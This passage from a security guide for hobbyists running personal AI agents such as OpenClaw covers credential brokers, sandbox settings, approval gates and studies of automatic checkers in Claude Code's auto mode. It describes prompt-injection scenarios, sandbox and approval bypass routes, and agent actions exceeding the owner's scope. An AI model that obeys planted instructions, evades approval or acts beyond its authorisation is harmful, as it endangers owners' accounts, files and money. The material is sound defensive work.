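2. The agent runs a command that needs the key. OpenClaw gives the command an encrypted placeholder.
3. The command's request goes through the proxy on the owner's machine, which checks the destination.
4. If the destination matches, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key and sends the request. Otherwise it refuses.

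An attacker who steals the placeholder can't use it from another computer. This would also prevent an accident Auth0 describes, in which an agent exports its settings to debug a problem and prints the secrets into a log or a public comment.

The proxy is of limited use to the home agent because it serves only commands that run directly on the owner's machine. Sandboxed commands get neither the placeholder nor the proxy. The commands that can use the proxy can therefore probably also open the database containing the real key. The proxy protects well against accidents and careless attackers, but an attacker who knows where OpenClaw keeps its secrets can bypass it.

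Other systems put the agent inside a sandbox and the broker outside. In NemoClaw, according to NVIDIA's *How do I keep an AI coding agent from leaking my API* (2026), the agent sends model requests to a local address, and OpenShell adds the real key on the host. Nous Research's Hermes Agent, a personal agent, has an optional proxy that does much the same for tools in containers. Nous Research's *Egress credential-injection proxy (iron-proxy)* states that the proxy covers only the sandbox and that the main program on the host still uses its keys directly. Keeping the broker outside the sandbox is a stronger arrangement than OpenClaw's, provided the sandbox hides the host's files.

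Brokers of this kind can't detect harmful requests, so an attacker who steers the agent can still have the broker attach the key to one, as long as it goes to a permitted site. OpenClaw also warns that a permitted service might repeat the key in its reply, revealing it to the agent. A broker is much safer if it offers only one action, like the program that can only save drafts.

### Permissions for a single task

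A token for making payments still works after the agent has paid the bill it was issued for, whereas a task-bound permission covers only the actions needed for one request, so the agent can't use it for the next one.

*Beyond OAuth* points out that OAuth scopes cover a type of operation but not the values used in it. If the owner asks the agent to pay this month's phone bill, an ordinary token might allow any payment to anyone. The paper proposes a system called PAuth, which uses the owner's request to work out which calls each service should expect, and signed records to tie the values in those calls to the task. A payment to an attacker's account would then fail, even though the agent has permission to pay the phone company.

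In tests on AgentDojo and a separate OpenClaw installation, PAuth allowed every legitimate task and blocked every malicious call. This compares well with CaMeL, which lost about half of its tasks on AgentDojo in Hu and colleagues' comparison, though the two tests differed. PAuth may still be vulnerable to false information. If the owner asks the agent to pay whatever account appears on the bill, PAuth might treat a payment to a thief's account on a forged bill as a legitimate part of the task.

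OAuth already has some of the necessary parts. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) lists extensions that restrict a token to one service, record that one party is acting for another, or describe a request in detail. A hobbyist can use these only if the service supports them.

Progent, a research system from 2025, applies similar limits on the owner's side, without needing the service's cooperation. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes Progent's rules, which allow or forbid a tool call based on conditions and specify what happens when a call is blocked. For example, a rule could permit a payment only if the recipient is the phone company. Ordinary code enforces the rules, so the model can't bypass them with persuasive text.

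Rules for tool calls are hard to write by hand without errors, and the guarantees in *Progent* (2025) depend on the rules being correct and complete. A language model can write the rules for each request, and Progent's prompts also let it revise them as tool results come in. But those results may contain an attacker's text, which could lead the model to loosen a rule. For a personal agent, it is safer to fix the rules before the agent reads anything from outside, as CaMeL does with its plan. Progent also checks only tool calls, so it does not stop the agent from giving its owner a misleading answer.

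MiniScope, another research system, chooses scopes automatically. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* explains that the system works out which scopes include others, then uses an optimisation program to find the set with the lowest total weight, based on weights assigned to each scope. The answer depends on those weights because there may be no single narrowest choice. Suppose an agent needs the name of one file. One scope shows the names of all files but not their contents, and another gives full access to a few files. Neither includes the other, so the owner has to decide whether a leak of every name or damage to a few files would be worse.

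### When a service offers only full access

Many consumer services offer only full access or none. A shop or phone company typically gives each customer one password, and anyone who logs in with it can do everything the customer can. OpenClaw also had this problem in July 2026, when anyone with the Gateway's shared token had full control, even if they asked for narrower permissions.

Owners can use the sharing features that services provide for families and colleagues to limit an agent's access. For example, an owner can often share a calendar with the agent's own account and choose whether the agent can only see events or also change them. This gives finer control than handing over the login, and the owner can stop sharing at any time.

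For an online shop, the agent's owner can create a second account and attach a prepaid card with a small balance. An attacker might still get the agent to buy something, but could spend no more than that balance. Banks rarely offer a similarly limited account, so the owner should not give the agent access to a bank account and should make those payments themselves.

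## Running the agent in a container or on its own machine

Narrow credentials limit what an agent can do with online accounts, but they don't stop it from running a command that wipes the owner's photos or opens the file where OpenClaw keeps its secrets. To prevent that, the owner has to separate the agent from the rest of the computer with a container, a virtual machine or a second computer.

### What each option isolates

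A container is an isolated environment that limits which files, processes and networks a program can reach. A program inside it can only read the folders that the owner has shared with the container. The program still uses the host computer's kernel, the core of the operating system, so an attacker who exploits a kernel flaw might escape. A virtual machine runs a second operating system, with its own kernel, on simulated hardware. Escaping from one usually takes a flaw in the simulation software, which is rarer than a kernel flaw. A spare computer has its own hardware and disk.

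| Option | What the agent still shares with the owner | What it costs a hobbyist |
|---|---|---|
| Container | The kernel, any shared folders and often the home network | No money and little memory, but some time spent on missing software and failed installations |
| Virtual machine | The physical computer, any shared folders and usually the home network | Several gigabytes of memory and disk, and a second operating system to update |
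| Spare computer | The home network and every account signed in on it | The price of the machine, electricity and upkeep |

All three protect about equally well against the agent's own mistakes, because an agent that tries to delete everything can delete only what is inside. The differences matter mostly against an attacker who knows of an unfixed flaw, and few attackers would use one on a hobbyist. A container is probably enough for most owners if they configure it correctly. On a Mac or a Windows PC, the widely used container software Docker already runs its containers inside a virtual machine.

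### Isolating the whole agent or only its tools

An owner can run all of OpenClaw in a container, or leave the Gateway on the host and isolate only the model's commands and file operations.

A container around the whole agent protects the owner's computer from the Gateway as well, including any malicious plugin running inside it. NemoClaw works this way. According to NVIDIA's *How do I prevent an AI coding agent from reading my SSH* (2026), OpenClaw can write only to a sandbox folder and a temporary folder, and the agent can't change these limits once the sandbox exists. But OpenClaw's transcripts and any stored keys may be in the container with the agent, where a command can read them.

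This arrangement can also take work to set up. Docker, the company that makes the container software, published a guide to running OpenClaw in one of its sandboxes with a model on the owner's computer. OpenClaw ignored the usual settings for sending traffic through the sandbox's proxy, so Docker had to write a script of about 20 lines to connect the two.

OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* explains that the built-in sandbox runs shell commands and file tools in a container, while the Gateway always stays on the host. Those commands can't open the Gateway's credentials folder unless the owner shares it. But plugins run inside the Gateway, so a mail plugin can send messages even if the container has no network connection. Claude Code's sandboxed shell has a similar limit. Anthropic notes that file tools and MCP servers still run directly on the host.

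Running the Gateway in a Docker container while also sandboxing its tools creates a risk, because the Gateway needs access to the host's Docker socket to start the sandbox containers. A program that controls the socket can usually start a new container with access to the host's whole disk, so a malicious plugin could use it to escape the Gateway's container. It is safer to run the Gateway in a virtual machine or on a spare computer and turn on the tool sandbox there.

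### OpenClaw's sandbox settings

OpenClaw's sandbox has three modes. The default, `off`, runs everything on the host, `all` runs every session in a sandbox, and `non-main` sandboxes every session except the agent's main one.

The `non-main` mode is easy to misunderstand because it leaves the main session outside the sandbox. The owner's direct messages go to that session by default, so when the owner asks there for a summary of an email, the agent reads a stranger's text while its tools run on the host. A minimal example in OpenClaw's documentation uses this mode, and a hobbyist who copies it could reasonably believe that the whole agent is sandboxed. An agent that reads anything from outside should use the `all` mode.

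The owner then chooses how much of the agent's workspace, its normal working folder, the sandboxed tools can reach. OpenClaw's *Workspace access* gives three choices:

| Setting | What the tools can reach |
|---|---|
| `none`, the default | A separate sandbox folder, which they can read and change |
| `ro` | The agent's workspace, which they can read but not change |
| `rw` | The agent's workspace, which they can read and change |

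Read-write access is convenient for an agent that edits documents, but the workspace also contains the agent's memory files. A planted instruction could lead the agent to alter those files, which it reads in later sessions. If the owner runs the sandbox on another computer over SSH, a standard way to control a machine remotely, the read-only setting (`ro`) doesn't by itself stop shell commands from changing files, so the remote computer's own permissions have to prevent it.

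OpenClaw creates one container per agent by default. The owner can choose one per session instead, so that a file downloaded during one forum visit isn't in the container for the next. A third setting, `shared`, puts all sandboxed sessions in the same container and ignores per-agent container settings. It is a poor choice when one agent reads and another acts, because both can leave files in the same place.

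The default container has no network connection, can't change its own system files and doesn't inherit the host's environment variables, where many programs keep keys. These are good defaults, but they make it harder to add software that a skill needs. The default image, the template from which OpenClaw creates the container, doesn't include Node, which many skills need. Installing software from inside the container requires turning on the network, making the system files writable and running as root, the account with full control of the container. Building a custom image that already contains the software avoids all three changes.

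**Folders OpenClaw refuses to share.** An owner can give the container extra folders from the host, but OpenClaw rejects some of them:

- system folders, such as `/etc` and `/dev`;
- folders that contain the Docker socket;
- common locations for credentials in the home directory, such as `.ssh`, `.aws` and `.config`.

It also follows symbolic links, which are files that point to another location, so an owner can't accidentally share a forbidden folder under another name.

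By default, OpenClaw also rejects any folder outside its permitted workspaces. An owner who wants to share a documents folder might switch off this rule with a setting whose name begins with `dangerouslyAllow`. After that, only the list of forbidden folders protects the rest of the disk, and the published list doesn't include a Mac's Library folder, where browsers keep their profiles. Copying the needed documents into the workspace is safer.

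OpenClaw's *Elevated mode* describes a setting that lets an agent run commands outside its sandbox. The setting works only if the owner has enabled it and put the sender on an allowlist. Adding `/elevated on` to a message applies the setting to that message only. If the owner sends the command alone, the setting stays on for the rest of the session, and the owner could easily forget about it.

The `ask` level has a misleading name. It does the same thing as `on`, which keeps whatever approval rules the owner has set. By default, OpenClaw requires no approval for commands on the host, so with default settings the agent probably doesn't ask before running them, even at the `ask` level.

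The allowlist has the confused-deputy problem again, because it checks who sent the message but not who wrote an email the agent reads while handling that message. Most hobbyists don't need elevated mode and should disable it. Denying the shell tool also works, because elevated mode can't restore a denied tool.

### Mistakes and how the audit reports them

OpenClaw's *Security audit checks* lists the findings that `openclaw security audit` can report. These concern isolation:

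| Mistake | Finding | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| The owner fills in the sandbox settings but leaves the mode off | `sandbox.docker_config_mode_off` | Warning |
| The owner requires commands to run in a sandbox that is off | `tools.exec.host_sandbox_no_sandbox_defaults` | Warning |
| The owner denies the file tools but leaves an unsandboxed shell | `tools.exec.fs_tools_disabled_but_exec_enabled` | Warning |
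| The container shares a system folder, a credential folder or the Docker socket | `sandbox.dangerous_bind_mount` | Critical |
| The container uses the host's own network connection | `sandbox.dangerous_network_mode` | Critical |
| Every sender on a chat service can use elevated mode | `tools.elevated.allowFrom.<provider>.wildcard` | Critical |
| Other machines can reach the Gateway without a password or token | `gateway.bind_no_auth` | Critical |
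| OpenClaw's folder is inside iCloud, Dropbox or Google Drive | `fs.synced_dir` | Warning |

The `--fix` option corrects none of these. The severity ratings are also a poor guide for a hobbyist. The dangerous folders and network modes count as critical, even though OpenClaw now blocks them unless the owner overrides it. Leaving the sandbox off after configuring it is a much more likely mistake, but it produces only a warning.

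When the sandbox is off, OpenClaw by default runs commands on the owner's computer without any error. An owner can set `tools.exec.host` to `sandbox` so that commands fail instead. The audit then warns about that setting, but a failed command is a much smaller problem than one that runs on the host by mistake.

An owner who has never configured a sandbox may get no finding about it. ClawBeat's *I Tested OpenClaw’s Security Boundaries* (2026), an AI-written summary of a test by Parvez Mohammed, describes an agent running on a Mac mini in October. The agent could read, change and delete files outside its workspace and run shell commands on the host, although it refused one request to create a file there. The workspace is only a starting folder unless the owner restricts the file tools or turns on the sandbox, so the refusal did not prove that the agent's access was limited.

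The audit flagged the missing sandbox in this test as critical, but only because the model was small. OpenClaw warns when a model with up to 300 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) has web or browser tools and no sandbox. The configured model had 1.5 billion. An owner using a commercial provider's model above that limit wouldn't get this warning for the same setup.

The audit also doesn't show which sessions `non-main` leaves outside the sandbox. OpenClaw's *sandbox vs tool policy vs elevated* recommends the command `openclaw sandbox explain`, which prints the active mode and whether a given session is in a sandbox. The owner can also check by putting a harmless text file on the desktop and asking the agent to read it.

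### What a container doesn't protect

Suppose the owner moves the original home agent, with all seven of its powers, into a container. They share no folders with it, but they copy in the mail login and leave the network open so that everything keeps working. The agent can no longer access the tax returns, photos and saved passwords on the computer.

If an email arrives with instructions to forward the owner's password-reset messages to a stranger and delete them, the agent can do so from inside the container, because the messages are on the mail provider's server and the agent has the login. The agent still has all three parts of the trifecta inside the container. Anthropic similarly warns that anything Claude Code can read can still leak if its isolation allows outgoing network traffic.

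A dedicated Mac mini has the same flaw if the owner signs in to their own accounts on it. The machine keeps the agent away from files stored only on the owner's laptop, but an Apple account can bring over photos, notes, contacts and messages. Some of those messages may contain login codes, which would help an attacker who can also read password-reset emails. The following table assumes that the model obeys the planted instruction:

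| What the instruction asks for | Agent on the owner's desktop | Agent in a container with a mail login and an open network | Agent on a Mac mini signed in to the owner's accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the family photos | Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds for any photos that sync to the Mac mini |
| Steal a tax return from the desktop's disk | Succeeds | Fails | Fails, unless the file syncs |
| Forward password-reset emails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
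| Buy something with a stored card | Succeeds | Succeeds if the browser inside is logged in to the shop | Succeeds if the browser is logged in to the shop |

Deleting synced photos on the Mac mini can also delete them from the owner's phone and laptop, so running the agent on separate hardware may not protect the photos.

OpenClaw gives a Mac mini on a desk as an example of its single-machine setup, and says that most of its recent hardening addresses multi-user threats that most users never encounter. Most users may never be attacked by other people on the same Gateway, but strangers' email reaches an agent even if only one person uses it. As well as a separate machine, the owner needs separate accounts for the agent and an allowlist for its network traffic.

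Isolation is more useful once the owner has split the home agent into three. The acting agent benefits most from the tool sandbox because it has the shell and the files. Its sandbox can use mode `all` and contain only the documents the agent is working on. The agent can still ruin those documents if it can edit them, so the owner should keep a backup that the agent can't reach.

The forum agent has no shell or file tools, so a tool sandbox adds little. The greater danger is that it shares a Gateway with the other two agents, so one process holds the credentials for all three. Giving the forum agent its own Gateway in its own container solves this. That container needs only the forum key, a way to reach the model and an empty folder, so a flaw in the Gateway's permission checks can't expose any mail.

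### How isolation has failed

OpenClaw describes its sandbox as "not a perfect security boundary". The CVE Program's *Authenticated Command Injection in OpenClaw Docker Execution via PATH Environment Variable* (2026), listed as CVE-2026-24763 in the public catalogue of software flaws, describes an early failure. PATH is a setting that lists the folders where a computer looks for programs. OpenClaw inserted its value, without making it safe, into shell commands built to run inside the container. A logged-in user who could change such settings could therefore influence which commands ran.

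The flaw had a severity score of 8.8 out of 10, and OpenClaw fixed it in version 2026.1.29. According to the record, the effect occurred within the container, so the flaw didn't necessarily expose the host. The potential harm depended on what the owner had put in the container.

Another flaw let programs escape the container more directly. NIST, the US standards agency, lists it in its vulnerability database with a score of 7.7. OpenClaw fixed it in version 2026.2.15 by blocking dangerous container settings, such as sharing the Docker socket, using the host's network or switching off the kernel's extra restrictions on containers. Both flaws were in how OpenClaw set up and used the container, and Docker's own isolation worked as designed.

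In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits published the broadest public examination of OpenClaw's code so far. It was part of Patch the Planet, a programme run with OpenAI in which AI models search open-source software for flaws. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, engineers review the findings before passing them to a project's developers.

ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), which summarises OpenClaw's own account, reports 24 confirmed flaws. Two were of high severity, 16 medium and six low, with none critical. Several kinds of mistake recurred:

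- Permissions didn't always carry over when an agent handled a request in several steps.
- OpenClaw had more than one internal name for the same thing, which led to inconsistencies.
- OpenClaw sometimes checked one resource or action and then used another.

The loss of permissions between steps matters most for an owner who has split an agent. Suppose the forum agent isn't allowed to run commands but can ask another session for work. If the restriction doesn't apply to that work, the other session may run commands with its own, wider permissions. This resembles the boundary laundering that Peters-Gill and colleagues found in CaMeL. Denying the forum agent the tools that start or message other sessions removes this route, even if OpenClaw doesn't track permissions correctly.

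The audit also showed that long-running processes need to keep checking their permissions, so that revoking access can stop work already under way. Until an owner has confirmed that this works, it is safest to restart the Gateway and recreate the containers after tightening any permission.

OpenClaw versions 2026.8.1 and 2026.7.33 fixed all the flaws that needed action, so an owner running an older version should update. More flaws are likely to turn up. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that the Patch the Planet programme found hundreds of bugs in its first week, with 64 proposed fixes and 51 reports filed across 19 projects. Attackers can search the same public code with similar models, so leaving a containerised agent running for months without updates is risky.

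## Asking for approval before consequential actions

Even in a sandbox with narrow credentials, the acting agent can send mail to permitted recipients, change the calendar and edit the documents it is working on. It needs these powers to be useful, but an attacker's text or a misunderstanding can lead it to misuse them. The owner can put the most serious actions behind a confirmation gate, where each action waits for approval by a person or a checking program. Meta's Rule of Two requires this kind of supervision for any agent that has all three of the properties the rule lists.

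Unlike the other restrictions, approval gates depend on the reviewer's attention. An agent without a mail tool can't send mail even if its owner is asleep, but a gate stops a bad email only if the reviewer notices something wrong with it.

### How a confirmation gate works

The software around the model has to hold the action back, because a model can ignore a written instruction to ask first. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* describes a gate of this kind for shell commands. With the gate set to ask a person, it works like this:

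1. The model requests a command.
2. OpenClaw compares the command with the owner's allowlist and runs it if it matches.
3. If it doesn't match, OpenClaw holds the command and sends the owner a prompt.
4. The owner allows the command once, allows it permanently or denies it.
5. OpenClaw runs an approved command and returns the result to the model. If the owner denies it, the model receives a refusal.

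The approval prompt can appear in OpenClaw's own apps or, according to OpenClaw's *Safer Than YOLO*, in chat services such as Telegram and Slack. By default, OpenClaw blocks the command if nobody answers in time.

OpenClaw offers five modes for shell commands on the host. The last column applies them to the agents discussed so far:

| Mode | What happens to a command | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
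| `deny` | OpenClaw blocks it | The forum agent and the mail reader |
| `allowlist` | It runs if it is on the list, and otherwise fails without a prompt | Scheduled jobs with a few known commands |
| `ask` | It runs if it is on the list, and otherwise waits for a person | The acting agent, if it needs the host at all |
| `auto` | It runs if it is on the list, and otherwise a second model reviews it | A coding agent that runs many different commands |
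| `full`, the default | It runs without an ordinary approval prompt | A machine with nothing on it worth protecting |

A preset called `cautious` selects the allowlist, prompts for everything else and blocks commands that nobody approves. It also sets commands to run on the host, so an owner who has set up a sandbox should change only the mode instead of applying the preset.

### Which actions deserve a gate

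Gates are most useful where a mistake is hard to reverse. For a personal agent, that mainly means sending, paying, deleting, installing and changing settings:

| Action | Why it is hard to reverse | What the prompt must show |
|---|---|---|
| Sending or posting | The recipient may read or copy it immediately | Every recipient, the full text and any attachments |
| Paying | The money may be unrecoverable | The amount, the payee and the source of the account number |
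| Deleting | There may be no backup | The names and number of the files, and whether they go to a bin |
| Installing | New code can steal data as soon as it runs | The publisher, the version and the access it will have |
| Changing settings | The agent may remove one of its own restrictions | The old value and the new one |

Reading, searching and drafting rarely need approval if the owner has already limited where data can go. Sometimes the owner can make an action reversible instead of requiring approval for it. For example, the agent can move files to a bin that empties after 30 days, or save an email as a draft, without asking.

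The facts in an approval prompt should come from the tool call. If the model writes the description, an attacker who has steered the model can also influence what the owner reads. OpenClaw lets the software that requests an approval attach a short summary of the action's scope. The summary gives the destination, the number of recipients and whether they are external for a message, the exact amount and payee for a payment, and the destination and whether the public can see it for a post. OpenClaw doesn't work these facts out from the command or the message text, so if the requesting software doesn't supply them, the prompt has no summary.

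Shell commands are harder to describe, because the same command can do different things on different computers. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that deletes a software project's temporary files and rebuilds the project. The command runs instructions from a file in the project. Those instructions delete only temporary files in one project but delete the source code and its history in another. A reviewer who sees only the command can't tell which will happen.

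A system called Caper saves a copy of a container's state, then runs the command there without network access. It records which files the command changed, which protected files it read and which connections it attempted. A second model compares this record with the user's request, and Caper either keeps the result or restores the saved copy. In a test with 102 tasks where a harmless-looking tool deleted or overwrote files, 7.8 percent ended in harm with Caper, compared with at least 35.3 percent for each of the six existing systems. Caper blocked only 1 percent of otherwise identical tasks where the tool was harmless.

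The reviewer in these tests was a model, so the tests don't show that people would do as well with the same record. Caper also can't undo anything that has left the container, such as a sent email. But a hobbyist can use the basic idea by having the agent list the files a command would delete before asking for permission to run it.

### What OpenClaw's approvals guarantee

An approval would be of little use if the agent could change the command afterwards, so OpenClaw ties each approval to the exact command and its inputs, the folder it runs in, any environment variables set for it and the program file that will run. If the command runs a script, OpenClaw also tries to tie the approval to the script file. OpenClaw refuses the run if it can't identify exactly one such file, or if that file has changed since the owner approved it.

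OpenClaw calls this file check "best-effort" because a script can load other files that the check doesn't cover. An owner could approve a harmless script that then loads a malicious file. The approval also doesn't limit what the command can do once it starts. The command can change any file its permissions allow. OpenClaw advises using sandboxing and host isolation where a strong boundary is needed.

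These checks apply to shell commands on the host or on a paired device, so a mail tool needs its own approval check. An owner who turns on `ask` mode and assumes that every serious action now needs approval may find that the agent can still send mail without it.

An agent that controls the screen might approve its own requests. On a Mac, OpenClaw keeps its approval panels out of its own screenshots and blocks its own mouse and keyboard control while a request is pending. These protections don't cover browser automation or other control software on the same machine. The home agent could therefore have used its original browser to bypass approval, if that browser could open OpenClaw's web interface. Approving requests on a phone that the agent can't control is safer.

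Permanent approval is a poor choice for any tool that sends messages, makes payments or deletes data. For an ordinary shell command, choosing "always allow" permits only the same command with the same inputs in the same folder, which is narrow enough for routine work. But for agents that run through OpenAI's Codex, permanently approving an MCP tool can allow it to run with any inputs. If the tool sends mail, permanently approving one harmless message could remove the approval prompt for every later recipient.

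**Scheduled jobs.** OpenClaw doesn't send approval requests from scheduled jobs to chat services, since a job that runs every half hour could fill a chat with them. A command that needs approval fails immediately unless the owner has OpenClaw's web interface or one of its apps connected. A permanent approval for a scheduled job covers one exact command in that job, and OpenClaw cancels it if the owner substantially edits the job. By default it doesn't expire, but the owner can set an expiry date.

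### How well people review prompts

People are poor at reviewing a long series of prompts. The best evidence comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). A research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a specially prepared environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was of interest. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

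Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused the command. Anthropic's automatic checker, given the same commands, blocked 937 (89 percent). The overlap shows how much the two would achieve together:

| | Checker blocked | Checker allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either a person or the checker could stop a command, together they would stop 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6 percent. That is only about half a percentage point more than the checker stops alone, and it requires a prompt at every step. People refused only 5 percent of the commands the checker missed, compared with about 15 percent of those it blocked, perhaps because the missed commands looked less dangerous.

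About 17 percent of testers refused the dangerous command early in a session, but only about 5 percent did after 50 or more prompts. This decline, called approval fatigue, is a good reason to ask less often. But fatigue explains only part of the problem, since about five in six testers approved the command even early in a session. If the prompts are still unexplained shell commands, an owner who sees fewer of them will probably still approve most of the bad ones.

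The testers were not working on their own projects and had no photos or savings at risk, so a hobbyist may be more careful. The study also doesn't show how people respond to an approval prompt written in ordinary words. "Send your tax return to this address" is much easier to judge than a line of code, especially for an owner who knows they didn't ask for it.

The pattern is similar in real use. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of individual permission prompts but reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents before starting work. Most prompts are probably for harmless commands, so a high approval rate is partly justified. People may also reject a plan because they dislike the approach, not because it is dangerous. Even so, the difference suggests that people read and consider plans, which many no longer do with individual prompts.

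### How automatic checkers work

An automatic checker is a second model that reviews the agent's actions in place of a person. The one in Anthropic's study is part of Claude Code's auto mode. Anthropic made this mode the default for individual and team plans in August 2026, and according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), later versions start in it on every plan.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how auto mode reviews actions. Reading files and editing them inside the project need no review. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a fast filter that decides only whether to block them. If the filter would block an action, it gets a second review with more reasoning. If the action is still blocked, the agent receives an explanation and usually tries something safer. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude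 Code starts asking the user instead.

The checker sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes all of the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the checker to approve an action. It also removes tool results, where an attacker's text would appear. This resembles the split between a reader agent and an acting agent, because the model that decides never sees the untrusted content. A separate filter scans tool results and warns the agent about suspected injections.

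In an early test, the checker missed 17 percent of 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in real sessions at Anthropic. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks Claude to clean up a proposed change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. A personal agent's checker could make the same mistake if the owner says "deal with the phone bill", which might mean paying it or just finding out why it is so high.

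OpenClaw has its own optional reviewer, used in `auto` mode, and the owner can choose a stronger model for it than for everyday work. When OpenClaw introduced the reviewer, it said the reviewer received the command, its inputs, the folder and some technical details. That list didn't include the owner's request. Without the request, a reviewer can judge whether a command looks risky but not whether the owner wanted it. At first the reviewer could approve only low-risk commands, but it can now approve medium-risk ones too. It can also deny a command or pass the decision to a person.

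### Whether checkers can replace structural limits

Anthropic's results have led to a dispute about whether a good checker makes structural limits unnecessary. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) quotes Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic, who wrote that the company should have titled its article "defeating the lethal trifecta". Willison agrees that a checker is better than asking people to approve every few steps, but notes that the checker still missed 11 percent of the dangerous commands. He wants more independent evidence about prompt injection.

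The strongest evidence for relying on checkers is a July 2026 test by Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with auto mode on. The test made ten attempts at each of 72 scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen. Claude Code can also still do nearly everything for its users, whereas agents built on CaMeL and similar designs often can't complete tasks they otherwise could.

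The checker contributed little to this result, however. Without it, the same test gave an average attack success rate of only 0.09 percent, so the models were already resisting almost every attack. Trajectory Labs had also tuned the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and attacks tuned against the newer models might do better. Codex's automatic review made more difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, reducing the attack success rate from 19.03 percent with full access to 5.83 percent. OpenClaw owners can choose among many models, so they can't assume that Anthropic's result applies to theirs.

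Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This is encouraging for auto mode, but users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Other tests are less favourable. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation that worked with Anthropic, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The checker missed 12 percent of them at first and 7 percent after Anthropic improved it. In August 2026, Johann Rehberger demonstrated an attack on auto mode that he said worked about 80 percent of the time. He concluded that unattended agents need a sandbox, a restricted network and no access to the owner's credentials, and Willison (2026) agrees in *Breaking Claude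 Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*.

Checkers also struggle when nobody is attacking. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode with AmPermBench, a set of 128 software-maintenance requests that make the goal clear but leave open exactly what the agent may touch. Of the actions that went beyond what the user was entitled to change, 81 percent got through, partly because more than a third of all actions were file edits that the checker never reviewed. Among the actions it did review, the checker still missed 70.3 percent of those that overstepped. Ji and colleagues say this doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17 percent, because they deliberately chose ambiguous requests.

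*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test in November with newer versions of three products. The checkers approved 54 percent of the out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80 percent in Alibaba's Qwen Code and 93 percent in Codex. They also blocked some permitted actions, and their blocking rates for permitted and out-of-scope actions did not differ by a statistically significant amount. Stronger checking models didn't approve fewer out-of-scope actions in Codex or Qwen Code.

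These results look contradictory partly because the tests measured different things:

| Test of Claude Code's auto mode | Who ran it | What got through |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly dangerous commands shown to testers | Anthropic, with a research company | 11% of commands |
| Real actions that went too far | Anthropic | 17% of 52 actions |
| Artificial attacks in coding sessions | Apollo Research, with Anthropic | 7% after improvements |
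| Planted instructions | Trajectory Labs, paid by Anthropic | 0 of 720 attempts |
| Ambiguous requests, April | Ji and colleagues | 81% of out-of-scope actions |
| Ambiguous requests, November | Yang and colleagues | 54% of 24 out-of-scope actions |

In the injection test, an attack counted as failed if the agent ignored it, even if the checker never made a decision. The other tests measured what happened after an agent proposed a bad action or researchers supplied one. The absence of successful attacks in the injection test is somewhat reassuring for an owner mainly worried about planted instructions, but it gives no assurance about vague requests that the agent misreads.

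Anthropic ran or commissioned all the favourable tests of its product, although it also reported the misses. All the tests in the table concern coding agents, whose changes to files a programmer can usually undo. A hobbyist can't recall an email once an agent has sent it. None of the tests covered OpenClaw's own reviewer.

Many earlier defences also did well only until someone seriously tried to break them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, adapting their attacks to each. Most of the 12 had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them. Auto mode was not among the 12 and may prove stronger. But testing it on a fixed set of attacks, even one that Anthropic hadn't seen, can't show how it would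 hold up against someone who keeps trying new approaches.

Checkers are a good replacement for constant approval prompts, but the evidence doesn't support using them in place of structural limits, which work even when a checker or a person misses a dangerous action. A checker is most useful for the powers an agent still needs after the owner has removed the rest. Anthropic says auto mode doesn't eliminate risk, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

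### Placing a few gates and showing the plan first

An owner who receives two or three prompts a day has time to read them, and each is easier to judge if the owner already knows what the agent intends to do. In Claude Code's plan mode, for example, the agent can read files and explore but can't edit anything until the user approves its plan, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Claude Code also has a short list of actions that it never approves automatically, such as using certain commands to delete critical folders.

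A plan works best if it states the limits of the task as well as the goal. A limit such as "only files in the Downloads folder that are more than a year old" takes very little effort to write. In Yang and colleagues' study, 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. When the researchers added a sentence stating what the agent could change, the checkers' miss rates on those actions fell from 67–92 percent to 8–26 percent. The agents proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 new runs with the limits stated. The researchers took these sentences from the benchmark's answer key, so they were always complete and correct, which an owner's won't be.

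Suppose the owner asks the acting agent to clear out old files and tell the landlord when they are moving out. The task could go like this:

1. The agent looks through the folder without changing anything and writes a plan. It will move 60 named files to the bin, leave everything in the tax folder alone and send one email to the landlord.
2. The owner notices that the list includes a scanned birth certificate, removes it and approves the rest.
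3. The agent moves the other 59 files without further prompts, because the owner can restore them.
4. The mail tool stops before sending and shows the landlord's address, the full text and any attachments.
5. The owner checks the moving date and approves that one message.

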